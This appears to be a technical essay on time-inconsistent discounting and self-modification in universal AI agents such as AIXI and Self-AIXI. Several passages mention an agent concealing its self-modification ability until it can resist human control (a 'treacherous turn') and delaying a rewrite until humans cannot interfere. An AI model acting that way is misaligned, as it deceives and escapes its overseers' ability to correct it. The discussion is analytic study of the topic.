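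The money pump is stronger evidence of an incentive to bind. If Thursday's agent could stop Friday's agent from accepting the second trade, it would take the first and gain 1.67. A sophisticated planner that can't bind itself does worse than this by 1.67 if the second offer depends on the first, and by 4.33 if it doesn't. An agent that expects to meet many such traders has more reason to bind itself than one that expects to meet none.

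Ahmed's main target is Parfit's proposed justification for discounting, that a person can rationally care less about the distant future because fewer memories, character traits and other psychological connections will link them to the person they will be then. Ahmed points out that some connections last longer than others. If half of a person's memories and a fifth of their character traits disappear each day, and both count equally, a unit of well-being two days ahead is worth 0.68 units one day ahead, while one three days ahead is worth 0.72 units two days ahead. The decline slows because the short-lived connections go first. If the person discounts in the same way every day, these weights are time-inconsistent and open to exploitation.

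Ahmed takes this as an objection to Parfit's justification. Someone who finds the justification convincing could instead conclude that the selves have good reason to disagree, and that the risk of exploitation is either worth accepting or a problem to solve by binding.

### Reversals caused by poor forecasts

An agent can also reverse its choices without its selves disagreeing about anything. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that is perfectly patient but finds distant rewards hard to judge. When it imagines a reward $t$ days ahead with a true value of $u_t$, it gets a signal

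$$s_t = u_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_t$ is zero on average and has a variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$, so it tends to be larger for more distant rewards. The agent knows that rewards of this type have an average value of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma_u^2$. Its best estimate combines this knowledge with the signal:

$$\mu + D(t)(s_t-\mu), \qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

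The less reliable the signal, the closer the estimate stays to the average. If that average is 0, the agent values a reward, on average, at $D(t)$ times its true value, which looks exactly like hyperbolic discounting.

With $\alpha=1$, this model reproduces the Monday example. Suppose the true values are 16 for Tuesday's reward and 30 for Wednesday's. On Monday, the agent's estimates average 8 and 10, so it usually prefers to wait. On Tuesday, it knows that Tuesday's reward is worth 16, but its estimate of Wednesday's averages 15, so it usually takes the 16. Gabaix and Laibson write that in such cases all agents would choose the earlier reward once it was available. But their formula implies that only a majority would, because some would get a signal high enough to make them wait.

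The agent has no reason to commit itself on Monday. On both days it wants the larger reward, and on Tuesday it will be better informed about which reward is larger. If it departs from Monday's choice on Tuesday, it does so because of information it would have wanted to use on Monday. By its own estimate, committing itself can't help and may leave it with a smaller reward.

An outsider who knew the true values might still want to bind this agent, because by taking the 16 it gives up a reward it would value more. Gabaix and Laibson compare it to a driver who sees a distant pothole and thinks it is small. Swerving means a loss of 2 and hitting the pothole a loss of 4, but from far away the driver estimates the damage at 1.3 on average and drives on. A promise to swerve would not replace the better eyesight the driver needs. Likewise, an agent of this kind that could modify itself would have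 reason to improve its forecasts but not to change its discount weights.

Choices alone may not be enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Gabaix and Laibson point out that their agent, who forecasts poorly, behaves like a naive hyperbolic discounter, who also sees no need for commitment. Better information should help distinguish them, since it makes the poor forecaster more patient but does not change the weights the hyperbolic discounter gives to future rewards. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same choice took the form of foraging. This fits their explanation, though they present poor forecasting as one of several causes of apparent impatience.

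Hyperbolic weights at one moment don't prove that an agent will reverse its choices, just as reversals don't prove that its weights are inconsistent. Ahmed discusses an agent that discounts rewards by its chance of surviving to collect them, but doesn't know how dangerous its surroundings are. For some beliefs about the danger, its chance of surviving $t$ days is $1/(1+t)$, so on Monday it gives Tuesday and Wednesday weights of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13$. If it is still alive on Tuesday, it has learned that its surroundings are probably safer than it feared. It now puts its chance of reaching Wednesday at $\tfrac13/\tfrac12=\tfrac23$, so it values the 30 at 20 and waits, as it planned on Monday.

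### Six reasons not to self-modify

An agent may leave its utility function unchanged even if its selves at different times really disagree. Miller and Yampolskiy give six possible reasons, most of which do not remove the incentive to self-modify.

Even if an agent's creators have made its utility function impossible to change, the agent still has reason to look for outside commitments or a way around the restriction.

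The agent may also dislike changing itself. If the dislike amounts to 3 by Monday's weights, it outweighs the gain of 2 from binding Tuesday's agent. But if both payments were ten times as large, the gain would be 20 and the agent would go ahead. Only an agent that refused to change itself however large the gain would have no incentive to do so. Miller and Yampolskiy also imagine a person who wants to marry someone extremely charitable, but dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. The person could remove the dislike, but might not want to become someone who doesn't mind being neglected. This example fits shifting discount weights less well, because the person has both desires at once, whereas Monday's agent has no wish for the 16 it would have to give up.

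An agent that can easily bind its successor in some other way has no need to modify itself. If it can remove the 16 from Tuesday's options, for example, it gets the full 10 by Monday's weights, and self-modification could add nothing. But the incentive to self-modify disappears only because the agent has already acted on its incentive to bind. An equilibrium policy that gave Monday's agent everything it wanted would remove both incentives.

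Two of the reasons explain why an agent that still wants to modify itself might wait for a better moment. An agent still under human control might hide its ability to modify itself until it was strong enough to resist, a strategy the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". An agent expanding into space might put off the change because the expansion of the universe carries some resources out of reach with every nanosecond it is delayed.

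A time-inconsistent agent may never reach a moment when it prefers to rewrite itself immediately. Suppose rewriting itself uses resources worth 6 that day and brings a benefit worth 10 the next day. If the agent weights outcomes by $1/(1+\text{delay})$, rewriting itself today is worth $-6+5=-1$, while doing it tomorrow is worth $-3+3.33=0.33$. A naive planner therefore decides every day to do it tomorrow. A sophisticated planner realises that tomorrow's self won't do it either, but still has no reason to do it today.

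The last reason comes from relativity. The rewrite that Miller and Yampolskiy propose requires later selves to track how much time has passed since the change, but time passes at different rates for objects that move very fast or are close to a black hole. If the agent sent a copy of itself to another solar system, the copy might return having experienced less time, and so prefer different trade-offs from the original. This makes a rewrite harder to design and possibly less effective, but the agent still gains from whatever part works. The effect is negligible for an agent that stays on Earth.

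### Commitment against flexibility

Uncertainty about the future gives an agent another reason to hesitate. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who plans how to divide a budget between spending now, $c$, and spending later, $k$, before knowing how urgent the present need will be. The planning self wants to maximise the average of $\theta U(c)+W(k)$, where $\theta$ measures that urgency and $U$ and $W$ are the utilities of spending now and later. The spending self learns $\theta$ but maximises $\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)$. If $\beta$ is less than 1, the spending self gives later spending less weight than the planning self does.

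Suppose the budget is 120, both utilities are logarithmic, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The planning self would like to spend 40 now if the need is low and 72 if it is high. With $\beta=0.7$, a spending self that is free to choose spends 50 or 82. If the planning self could commit only to a single amount, it would choose 60. That is worse here than leaving the spending self free, because a fixed amount ignores the need. Fixing the amount is better only when $\beta$ is below about 0.58.

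A more carefully designed commitment can do better than both. If the planning self allows only two amounts, 40 and 72, a spending self with $\beta=0.7$ and a low need chooses 40, because 72 would leave too little for later. The planning self then gets exactly what it wants. This works if $\beta$ is at least about 0.575. Below that, the planning self has to offer amounts further from its ideal, and when $\beta$ is a third or less, it can do no better than the fixed 60. Amador and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any two levels of need. When needs can vary continuously, the best commitment always includes a minimum level of saving. At the highest levels of need, an unconstrained spending self would spend more than the planning self would want for any need, so flexibility there has no value.

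The conflict between commitment and flexibility arises because only the spending self knows how urgent the need is. If an outsider could verify the urgency, a contract could specify the right amount for each case, though it might still have gaps. Halac and Yared point out that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so leaving governments some discretion may be best. An agent that can rewrite its successor's weights avoids the problem, as in the earlier example with an uncertain Wednesday payment. With $\beta$ set to 1, its successor will spend 40 or 72 as the need requires.

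## What the agent would turn itself into

An agent that can freely rewrite its successors' discount weights would do better to keep the weights it has on the day of the rewrite and attach them to calendar dates, which is fixed-date discounting, than to switch to geometric discounting. Geometric discounting is a common answer for what a hyperbolic discounter would choose, because geometric weights never cause reversals.

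### Why the agent keeps its present weights

Suppose the agent at step $k$ can give all its successors any list of weights. If the list is a multiple of $d^k$ over the remaining steps, every successor will rank plans as the present self does, so the present self gets the most that any policy could give it. Any other list weighs some pair of steps differently from $d^k$. A successor may then have to choose between a payment at one of those steps and a payment at the other. If the ratio of the payments falls between the ratios at which the present self and the successor would each be indifferent, the successor will choose the payment that the present self ranks lower. So only a multiple of $d^k$ gives the present self the best result in every environment, and that list is geometric only if $d^k$ is.

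This fits Lattimore and Hutter's consistency theorem, which requires every later discount vector to be a rescaling of the first. Definitions of universal agents often use fixed-date weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, gives the reward at step $k$ the weight $\gamma_k$, whatever step the agent has reached.

Miller and Yampolskiy arrive at fixed-date discounting by a different route. Their agent starts with weights of $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the delay, and rewrites them as

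$$\frac{1}{1+t+m},$$

where $m$ is the time since the rewrite. If the rewrite happens on day 0, then on day $m$ a reward $t$ days ahead falls on day $s=t+m$, so its weight is $1/(1+s)$. As the reward comes one day closer, $t$ falls by 1 and $m$ rises by 1, and the weight stays the same.

### A choice between 16 and 18

Suppose that the agent will choose on day 10 between 16 that day and 18 on day 11. On day 0 it values the 16 at $16/11$, about 1.45, and the 18 at $18/12$, or 1.5, so it wants to wait. What happens on day 10 depends on what the agent has done to itself:

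| What the agent did on day 0 | Value of the 16 on day 10 | Value of the 18 on day 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed its weights | 1.45 | 1.5 | Waits |
| Nothing | 16 | 9 | Takes the 16 |
| Adopted a geometric factor of $\tfrac12$ | 16 | 9 | Takes the 16 |
| Adopted a geometric factor of $\tfrac23$ | 16 | 12 | Takes the 16 |

Neither $\tfrac12$ nor $\tfrac23$ gets the agent to wait. Both factors are natural candidates because the day-0 self gives day 1 half the weight of day 0, and day 2 two thirds of the weight of day 1.

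A factor above $\tfrac89$, such as 0.9, would make the agent wait for the 18 on day 10. But it would also make the agent wait if the same choice came up on day 1, when the day-0 self prefers the 16, valuing it at 8 and the 18 at only 6. The day-0 self wants the 16 if the choice comes before day 7, is indifferent on day 7, and wants to wait if it comes later. A geometric agent makes the same choice on every day, so no single factor can match these preferences. If the agent had to pick one factor and expected to face the choice on both day 1 and day 10, it would pick one below $\tfrac89$, because by its day-0 weights, taking the 16 on day 10 loses only about 0.05, while waiting on day 1 loses 2.

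Switching to geometric discounting can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the agent will choose on day 10 between 1 that day and 50 on day 20. Its day-0 self values these at 0.09 and 2.38, so it wants to wait. Without modification, its day-10 self will value the 50 at $50/11$, about 4.5, and wait. If it switches to geometric discounting with a factor of $\tfrac23$, its day-10 self will value the 50 at only $50\times(\tfrac23)^{10}$, about 0.87, and take the 1.

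### Where the common claim comes from

One source of the claim is Strotz's result that if weights depend only on delay, only geometric weights are consistent. But an agent that can rewrite its weights doesn't have to keep them dependent on delay alone. *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin, 2009) challenges the conventional reading of Strotz, that only exponential (geometric) discounting allows consistent behaviour, and gives examples of hyperbolic discount functions that are consistent.

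The term "exponential" adds to the confusion. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses it for any discounting whose rates belong to calendar dates, even if the rates change from year to year. He imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year until 2015 and 5 per cent after that, because he expects her to become more patient. This plan causes no preference reversals, but there would be reversals if the 10 per cent rate always applied to the next seven years, whatever the current year was. Rasmusen also shows that weights attached to dates can have exactly the shape of a hyperbola. In his terminology, a hyperbolic discounter would become exponential but would not necessarily adopt a constant discount factor.

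Halevy (2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences. Preferences are time-consistent if all the agent's selves rank the options the same way. They are stationary if adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one the agent prefers. They are time-invariant if later selves treat a given delay just as the present self does. Halevy proves that any two of these imply the third. A hyperbolic discounter has only time invariance. It can become consistent by keeping time invariance and making its preferences stationary, which leads to geometric discounting, or by giving up time invariance, which leads to fixed-date discounting.

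To become stationary, the day-0 self would have to change its own ranking of the 16 and the 18 on some days. If it gives up time invariance instead, it keeps all its own rankings and changes only those of its successors, which is the purpose of the rewrite. Wolfgang Schwarz finds time consistency intuitively appealing but not stationarity, and describes preferences about drinking wine that are time-consistent without being stationary.

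The same distinction matters for an agent that combines several people's preferences, which Miller and Yampolskiy consider a possible origin for an AGI's utility function. Suppose one person has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and another has 0.9. Their average weights for the first three days are 1, 0.7 and 0.53. These weights are not geometric, although each person's are, because the second is 0.7 times the first and the third is about 0.76 times the second. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that a group's preferences can still be time-consistent if they aren't required to be time-invariant. An agent with these average weights could therefore make itself consistent by attaching them to fixed dates, without adopting either person's discount factor or one in between.

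abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, agrees that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its weights to one point in time. But the post also describes how people might arrive at a constant factor. Unable to make their future selves more patient, they may accept that they will always discount steeply, as in advice to "live in the present". Miller and Yampolskiy's argument that an agent can't prefer its successors' weights to its own rules this out for an agent that can impose its weights. It remains possible for one that can't. The post offers no direct evidence that people do this, and in the comments below it, abramdemski concedes that assuming a mental drive towards consistency was perhaps a mistake.

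### Patience that grows with age

An agent that fixed its weights on day 0 becomes more patient as it gets older, because it moves from the steep part of the hyperbola to the flat part while the weights stay the same. On day $k$ it gives the next day a weight of $(k+1)/(k+2)$ relative to the current one, which is $\tfrac12$ on day 0, $\tfrac{11}{12}$ on day 10 and $\tfrac{101}{102}$ on day 100. The delay that halves a reward's weight relative to an immediate one grows from 1 day on day 0 to 11 days on day 10 and 101 days on day 100.

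Fixed-date weights don't always make an agent more patient over time. Rasmusen says he might use a discount rate of 3 per cent for the present but 15 per cent for 2058, when he expects to be in his "second childhood". That plan is also consistent, but under it he would become less patient in old age. An agent's patience grows only if its weights on the day of the rewrite fall more slowly at longer delays, as hyperbolic weights do.

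An agent that grows more patient over time can end up acting patiently even if it starts out very impatient. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, Strulik (2017) finds that, with consistent hyperbolic discounting, a renewable resource such as a stock of fish always settles at the level that gives the largest sustainable yield, however high the discount rate is at first. With a constant positive discount rate, an owner normally keeps a smaller stock, because some of the fish are worth more now than the extra growth they would provide later. With hyperbolic discounting, this reason disappears as the rate falls towards zero.

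Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent with fixed-date weights of $t^{-1.01}$. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or spend six steps earning a reward of 1,000. For about the first 100 steps it took only the small rewards, then it alternated between the two, and towards the end of the 200 steps it pursued only the large ones. The researchers tested for reversals and found none. The agent earned 15,412 in total, compared with 33,000 for always pursuing the large reward and 792 for never doing so.

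The long delay is probably due partly to the planning method, because the weights alone can't explain it. At the first step, the 1,000 is six steps into the agent's life and worth about 164, while six rewards of 4 are worth less than 10 in total. An agent that planned perfectly would have pursued the large reward from the start. But the program estimated values by random sampling, and Lamont and colleagues had to adjust the sampling specifically for these weights.

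Some results about universal agents don't extend to an agent whose horizon keeps growing. *A Model-Free Universal AI* generalises its theorems to consistent weights with a finite sum, but only if they fall faster than geometric ones, which keeps the horizon bounded. Weights of $1/(1+s)$ have an infinite sum and fall more slowly than geometric ones. But Hutter sees a growing horizon as an advantage, because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Five moves, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

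### Which self makes the rewrite

The agent keeps the weights it has when it modifies itself, so the result depends on which self first gains the power to rewrite. Suppose the agent can't modify itself until day 10. Its day-10 self gives day 10 a weight of 1 and day 11 a weight of $\tfrac12$, and it fixes these weights instead of the ones the agent had on day 0. It then takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy define $m$ as the time since the agent modified its preferences, but when they discuss relativity, they describe it as the time since the agent was created. The two are the same if the agent rewrites itself on its first day. If it rewrites itself on day 10, measuring $m$ from its creation would give its successors the day-0 weights, and the agent would wait for the 18. The day-10 self values the 16 at 16 and the 18 at 9, so by its own weights it would lose 7 by waiting. It would therefore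 measure $m$ from the rewrite.

The difference between an early and a late rewrite matters less as time passes:

| Day on which the agent chooses between 16 now and 18 tomorrow | Weights fixed on day 0 | Weights fixed on day 10 | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Waits | Takes the 16 | Takes the 16 |
| 15 | Waits | Takes the 16 | Takes the 16 |
| 20 | Waits | Waits | Takes the 16 |

The day-0 self, judging by its own discount weights, prefers a rewrite on day 10 to none. An agent that fixed its weights on day 10 is more patient in any later choice between an earlier and a later payment than one that never fixed them, but less patient than one that fixed them on day 0. So whenever it chooses against the day-0 self's wishes, the agent without a rewrite would have made the same choice.

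The day-0 self would still rather make the rewrite itself, and has reason to give something up to gain the power to do so sooner. The delays that Miller and Yampolskiy describe, such as waiting until humans can no longer interfere, therefore have a further disadvantage, because postponing the rewrite lets a later self choose the weights.

### An agent with a constant horizon

An agent that fixes its weights can end up with a goal that soon runs out. If a constant-horizon agent fixes its weights at step 1, it becomes an agent with a fixed lifetime, which will always care about steps 1 to $H$ and never about any step after them.

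With a horizon of two steps, this prevents endless delay. In the environment where the reward for stopping keeps growing, the agent now waits once and collects $\tfrac23$ at step 2.

From step 3 onwards, however, every action is equally good by the agent's weights. The agent might carry on as before, do nothing, or rewrite itself to pursue some other goal. It would have no reason to resist being switched off or to avoid causing damage. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this case by requiring every discount vector to give some weight to the present or the future. They use an arbitrary rule to break ties between equally good policies, and for this agent that rule would determine everything it did after step 2.

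Whether the rewrite looks like an improvement from outside depends on the environment. Suppose the agent has a job that pays 1 for each step it works, for 100 steps. Without a rewrite, it always cares about the current step, so it works every step and collects 100. After the rewrite, it is certain to work only the first two steps. The first self values both outcomes at 2, so it has no reason to prefer the one that pays 100. The agent would have no motive to rewrite itself if it expected only the job, but it would have one if it thought it might face the growing reward instead.

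A more careful rewrite would be worth just as much to the first self. The fixed weights could expire after step 2, leaving later selves to look two steps ahead again, or the agent could use later rewards to break ties. Since the first self is indifferent between these versions, the agent's designers could set a default to decide which one it adopts. They can't rely on consistency to correct a horizon that was too short, because the rewrite preserves the weights the agent has at the time.

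### Clocks and copies

An agent with fixed-date weights needs a clock, unlike a geometric agent, which weighs tomorrow against today in the same way every day. If the clock resets to 0 on day 10, the agent will weigh day 11 at half of day 10 and take the 16, as if it had never rewritten itself. A smaller error may do no harm, since the agent still waits in that choice if its clock reads more than 7. An error of a given size also matters less as the agent gets older. On day 1,000, a clock that is 10 days slow changes the weight of the next day, relative to the current one, by only about 0.00001.

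In Lattimore and Hutter's model, the agent can tell the current time step from the length of its history. A real agent's step count can differ from the calendar. If an agent relies on its step count and someone restores it on day 100 from a copy saved on day 10, it will be as impatient as it was on day 10. A new copy that counted from its own creation would be as impatient as the original was on day 0. Each copy therefore has to inherit the date of the original rewrite and check the current date against an outside source.

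Time dilation, the relativistic effect behind the last of Miller and Yampolskiy's six reasons, raises the same problem even when every clock is accurate. Suppose an agent fixes its weights in year 0 and sends a copy to another solar system and back at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light. When the copy returns, 100 years have passed by the original's clock but only 10 by its own. Both are then offered 16 now or 17 in a year. The original values the 17 at $17\times\tfrac{101}{102}$, about 16.8, and waits. The copy values it at $17\times\tfrac{11}{12}$, about 15.6, and takes the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy offer no solution.

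The agent could solve this by choosing a reference clock, such as the one at home, when it rewrites itself. The travelling copy can work out how much time has passed there from a record of its own speed. On its return it will use the same year as the original and make the same choice. Any clock will work as long as all the copies use it, because consistency requires only that each reward's weight not depend on which self or copy is evaluating it.

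Switching to geometric discounting would solve only part of the problem. Two copies with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would agree after the journey, whatever their clocks showed. But during the journey, ten years pass at home for each year on board. If each copy discounted by its own clock, a payment due at home in ten years would have a weight of 0.35 for the original and 0.9 for the traveller. To agree on its weight, they too would need to use a common clock.

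## Whether a universal agent foresees its own reversals

An agent has no reason to lock in its discount weights unless it foresees that its later selves will use different ones. AIXI doesn't foresee this, because at every step it plans as though its present weights will govern all its later choices. If those weights are time-inconsistent, it is therefore a naive planner. Some newer universal agents predict their own actions, and they could learn from experience that they break their plans.

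### How AIXI plans

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI by a formula for its action at each step $k$:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{m_k}}\sum_{e_{m_k}}\left(r_k+\dots+r_{m_k}\right)\,\xi(e_k\dots e_{m_k}\mid h,\,a_k\dots a_{m_k})$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a_i$ and $e_i$ are the action and percept at step $i$, $r_i$ is the reward contained in $e_i$, and $\xi$ is the mixture of all computable environments. The sums average over possible percepts, and the maximizations pick the best action at each step. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action.

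The number $m_k$ is the last step that the agent takes into account at step $k$. If it never changes, the agent has a fixed lifetime. If $m_k=k+H-1$, the agent has a constant horizon of $H$ steps, which moves forward with it. For other kinds of discounting, a weighted sum replaces the plain sum of rewards:

$$d^k_k\,r_k+d^k_{k+1}\,r_{k+1}+d^k_{k+2}\,r_{k+2}+\dots$$

Every weight in this sum comes from the vector $d^k$. The maximization over $a_{k+1}$ represents the agent's next choice, but AIXI computes it with the weights from step $k$. At step $k+1$, AIXI runs the whole formula again with $d^{k+1}$ and may choose something else. Hutter points out that the agent uses the plan from step $k$ only to choose its action at that step, and that the next plan can differ if the horizon moves. In his 2006 paper on discounting, he describes the result as "agents that change their mind". Lattimore and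 Hutter call this behavior the mixed policy and attribute it to an agent that believes it is time-consistent but may not be.

In the example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, Monday's formula gives the choice a value of 10, whereas a sophisticated planner would value it at 8. With consistent weights, the two methods always give the same answer, so AIXI's assumption about its later selves does no harm.

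Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. One option he discusses weights the reward at step $k$ by $k^{-\alpha}$. Another counts all rewards equally up to a horizon proportional to the agent's age. Only the first is time-consistent, because the weight of a reward depends only on when it arrives, although Hutter says the two behave in qualitatively the same way and both do make the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Suppose an agent of the second kind always looks as many steps ahead as it has lived, and can have either a reward of 1 at step 12 or a reward of 5 at step 20. At step 10 it sees only as far as step 19 and plans to take the 1. At step 11 it sees as far as step 21 and prefers the 5. With weights of $k^{-2}$, it would have preferred the 5 all along.

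An agent can also put off its reward for ever without any reversal. In another of Hutter's examples, only holidays give reward, and an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row can then take $l$ days of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer the lifetime, the longer it should work first, and an agent planning for an unlimited lifetime without discounting may work for ever, because there is no best day to stop. Its selves at different times all weigh every day equally, so they have no disagreement that a commitment could resolve.

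### What AIXI would give up for a commitment

AIXI sees no gain in restricting its later choices, whatever its discount weights. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies open to it and $\Pi'$ the smaller set that would remain after a commitment. Since AIXI assumes that its successors will follow its present plan, it estimates the gain from the commitment as

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'}V_k(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_k(\pi)\le 0.$$

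The best policy in a subset can't be better than the best policy in the full set. On Monday, binding is actually worth 2, but AIXI values it at 0, so it wouldn't give up anything to make Tuesday's self wait.

For the same reason, others can bind it for a very small payment. If someone offers AIXI 0.01 on Monday to have the 16 removed, it accepts, because it doesn't intend to take the 16 anyway. This happens to serve Monday's self well. But AIXI would also accept 0.01 for agreeing to pay a fine of 0.5 if it takes the 16. On Tuesday, the 16 less the fine is worth 15.5 and waiting is worth 15, so it takes the 16 and pays the fine. An outsider who understood its discounting could repeat this trade every week.

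Self-modification is a slightly different case because Hutter's model treats the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols but cannot read or write each other's working memory. AIXI's beliefs therefore cannot represent an action that rewrites its program. If AIXI had such an action, it would judge the action only by the percepts it expected to follow.

This puts AIXI in the position of the ignorant agent Everitt and colleagues describe. AIXI would be indifferent both to a rewrite that fixed its weights and to one that made its later selves even more short-sighted, as long as neither affected what it observed or lost in the world. It might fix its weights by accident, but would have no motive to do so.

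### Why experience does not correct the mistake

One might expect AIXI to notice after a hundred Tuesdays that it always takes the 16. The record of its own actions is in its history, and AIXI is an extremely good learner. But it learns only about its environment. When it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and receives percept $e$, it updates the weight $w$ of each possible environment $\nu$ by Bayes' rule:

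$$w(\nu\mid h\,a\,e)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h\,a)}{\xi(e\mid h\,a)}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave a high probability to the percept, given the action. Environments don't predict the action itself, so none gains or loses weight because the agent took the 16 instead of waiting. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" when he proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth. On the next Monday, AIXI again fills in Tuesday's action by maximizing with Monday's discount weights, and again expects to wait.

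The agent's habit of taking the 16 doesn't even make it doubt that waiting would bring the 30. A rival hypothesis is that the agent will get 16 on Tuesday whatever it does. As long as the agent takes the 16, this hypothesis and the one that waiting brings the 30 predict exactly the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. Hutter notes a related difficulty in proving that AIXI acts well, because accurate predictions for the actions it takes don't guarantee accurate predictions for the alternatives.

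He also mentions building the mixture differently, by treating the agent's actions as random variables, like its percepts, and having the agent condition on them afterwards. This mixture would forecast the agent's next actions, but the forecast would not affect the agent's foresight if the planning formula still filled in later actions by maximization. The agent has to use the forecast in its plans to become sophisticated.

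### Agents that choose their own programs

Orseau and Ring's 2011 self-modifying agents come closer to this because their actions include choosing the program that will act next. According to Everitt and colleagues, these agents use a value function equivalent to the realistic one, so they predict what a program will do before they install it.

Their horizon function allows time-inconsistency, as Hibbard's examples show, and a realistic agent with inconsistent weights would have an incentive to bind its successors. One example is the agent with a two-step horizon that faces a growing payment for stopping. If it keeps a program that recalculates its plan at every step by the naive method, it can predict that the program will keep postponing the stop. It can instead install a program that moves on once and then stops, which gives it $\tfrac23$.

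The agent can do this without finding an equilibrium between its selves, because it can choose a program simple enough to predict. It faces the harder problem of finding an equilibrium only if it can't change its program.

In 2012, Orseau and Ring considered space-time embedded agents, which their environment can also modify. The agent's next program then depends on events as well as on its own choices. Whether the agent has a motive to bind its successors depends on who evaluates the program and when. If a designer selects the first program by estimating all its consequences with a single list of weights, the best program already acts by those weights at every later step. It has no reason to bind its successors against their own discounting, though it may still need to protect them from the environment. If the program instead re-evaluates its future at each step with weights that slide forward,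 its successive selves can disagree, and the motive to bind them returns.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI learns to predict itself in the same way that AIXI learns to predict its environment. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), give it a second mixture, $\zeta$, over possible policies that it might be following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

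The weight $\omega$ of a policy rises whenever the agent takes an action to which that policy gave a higher probability than the mixture did. $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI picks the action with the highest such value. It maximizes only over the current action, and it uses a forecast of its own behaviour where AIXI would maximize over later actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

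Catt and colleagues consider only geometric discounting, under which Self-AIXI has no reversals to discover. But the same design works with shifting weights if the agent evaluates each forecast by the weights of the present step. Suppose it faces the choice between 16 and 30 every week, and a simple self-model gives its chance of waiting as $(w+1)/(n+2)$, where $w$ is the number of times it has waited and $n$ is the number of Tuesdays so far. If $p$ is this chance, Monday's value of facing the choice is $10p+8(1-p)=8+2p$. With an agent that has taken the 16 every time, the self-model gives these values:

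| Tuesdays so far | Predicted chance of waiting | Monday's value of facing the choice | Apparent value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 8.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 8.02 | 1.98 |

For AIXI, the last two columns would be 10 and 0 in every row. Self-AIXI's estimates approach the true values of 8 and 2. After a single lapse, Self-AIXI would accept 9 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's choice, and it would give up more for a commitment as the lapses accumulated.

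Self-prediction also keeps the agent with a two-step horizon from waiting forever, at least with this kind of self-model. Suppose it begins 95 per cent confident that its next self will stop and collect the payment, as if it had seen itself stop in 19 cases out of 20. It needs more than 75 per cent confidence to move on at step 1, so it moves on. Having seen itself do so, it lowers its confidence to 19/21, or about 90 per cent. This is just above the 89 per cent it needs at step 2, so it moves on again. At step 3 its confidence is 86 per cent, below the 94 per cent it needs, so it stops and collects $\tfrac34$.

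### What the self-model converges to

Suppose the self-model becomes exact, so that $\zeta$ predicts Self-AIXI's choice after every history. Each self then takes the best action by its own weights, given what its successors will actually do. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for an equilibrium policy, with the agent's beliefs in place of the true environment. Self-AIXI can converge to AIXI under geometric weights because a policy that no single self can improve is then also the best policy overall. If the weights are inconsistent, an exact self-model would instead make the agent a sophisticated planner, and its behavior would differ from AIXI's.

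Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agent, Self-AIXI doesn't need to know its future discount vectors, because it predicts its future actions from its past ones. This works only if the future resembles the past. An agent whose discount weights are about to change for the first time has no record of how it behaves with the new ones, so it may be as naive about the change as AIXI.

Even under geometric discounting, the proof of convergence has gaps. Catt and colleagues show that if an agent can expect to gain little from changing any single action, its total shortfall from the best policy is also small. Their argument requires that the shortfall after actions the agent doesn't take isn't much larger than after those it does. They only conjecture that Self-AIXI usually satisfies this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* repeats an objection by Wyeth (2025) that the proof relies on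 unjustified assumptions, and proposes that Self-AIXI should sometimes act at random. Random actions would also help an agent with shifting weights. Once it starts taking the 9 on Mondays, it no longer sees what it does on Tuesdays. An occasional random refusal would let it see this again.

A second difficulty is that Self-AIXI's own policy has to be among the policies in its mixture $\zeta$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this crucial to the result. Catt and colleagues note that one can add the mixture $\xi$ to the environments it is made from, and suggest doing the same with policies. But adding Self-AIXI's policy to $\zeta$ changes the forecast, and so may change the policy. The 2025 papers on embedded agents and on games both use reflective oracles to resolve this circularity. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about programs that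 can themselves consult it, answering at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

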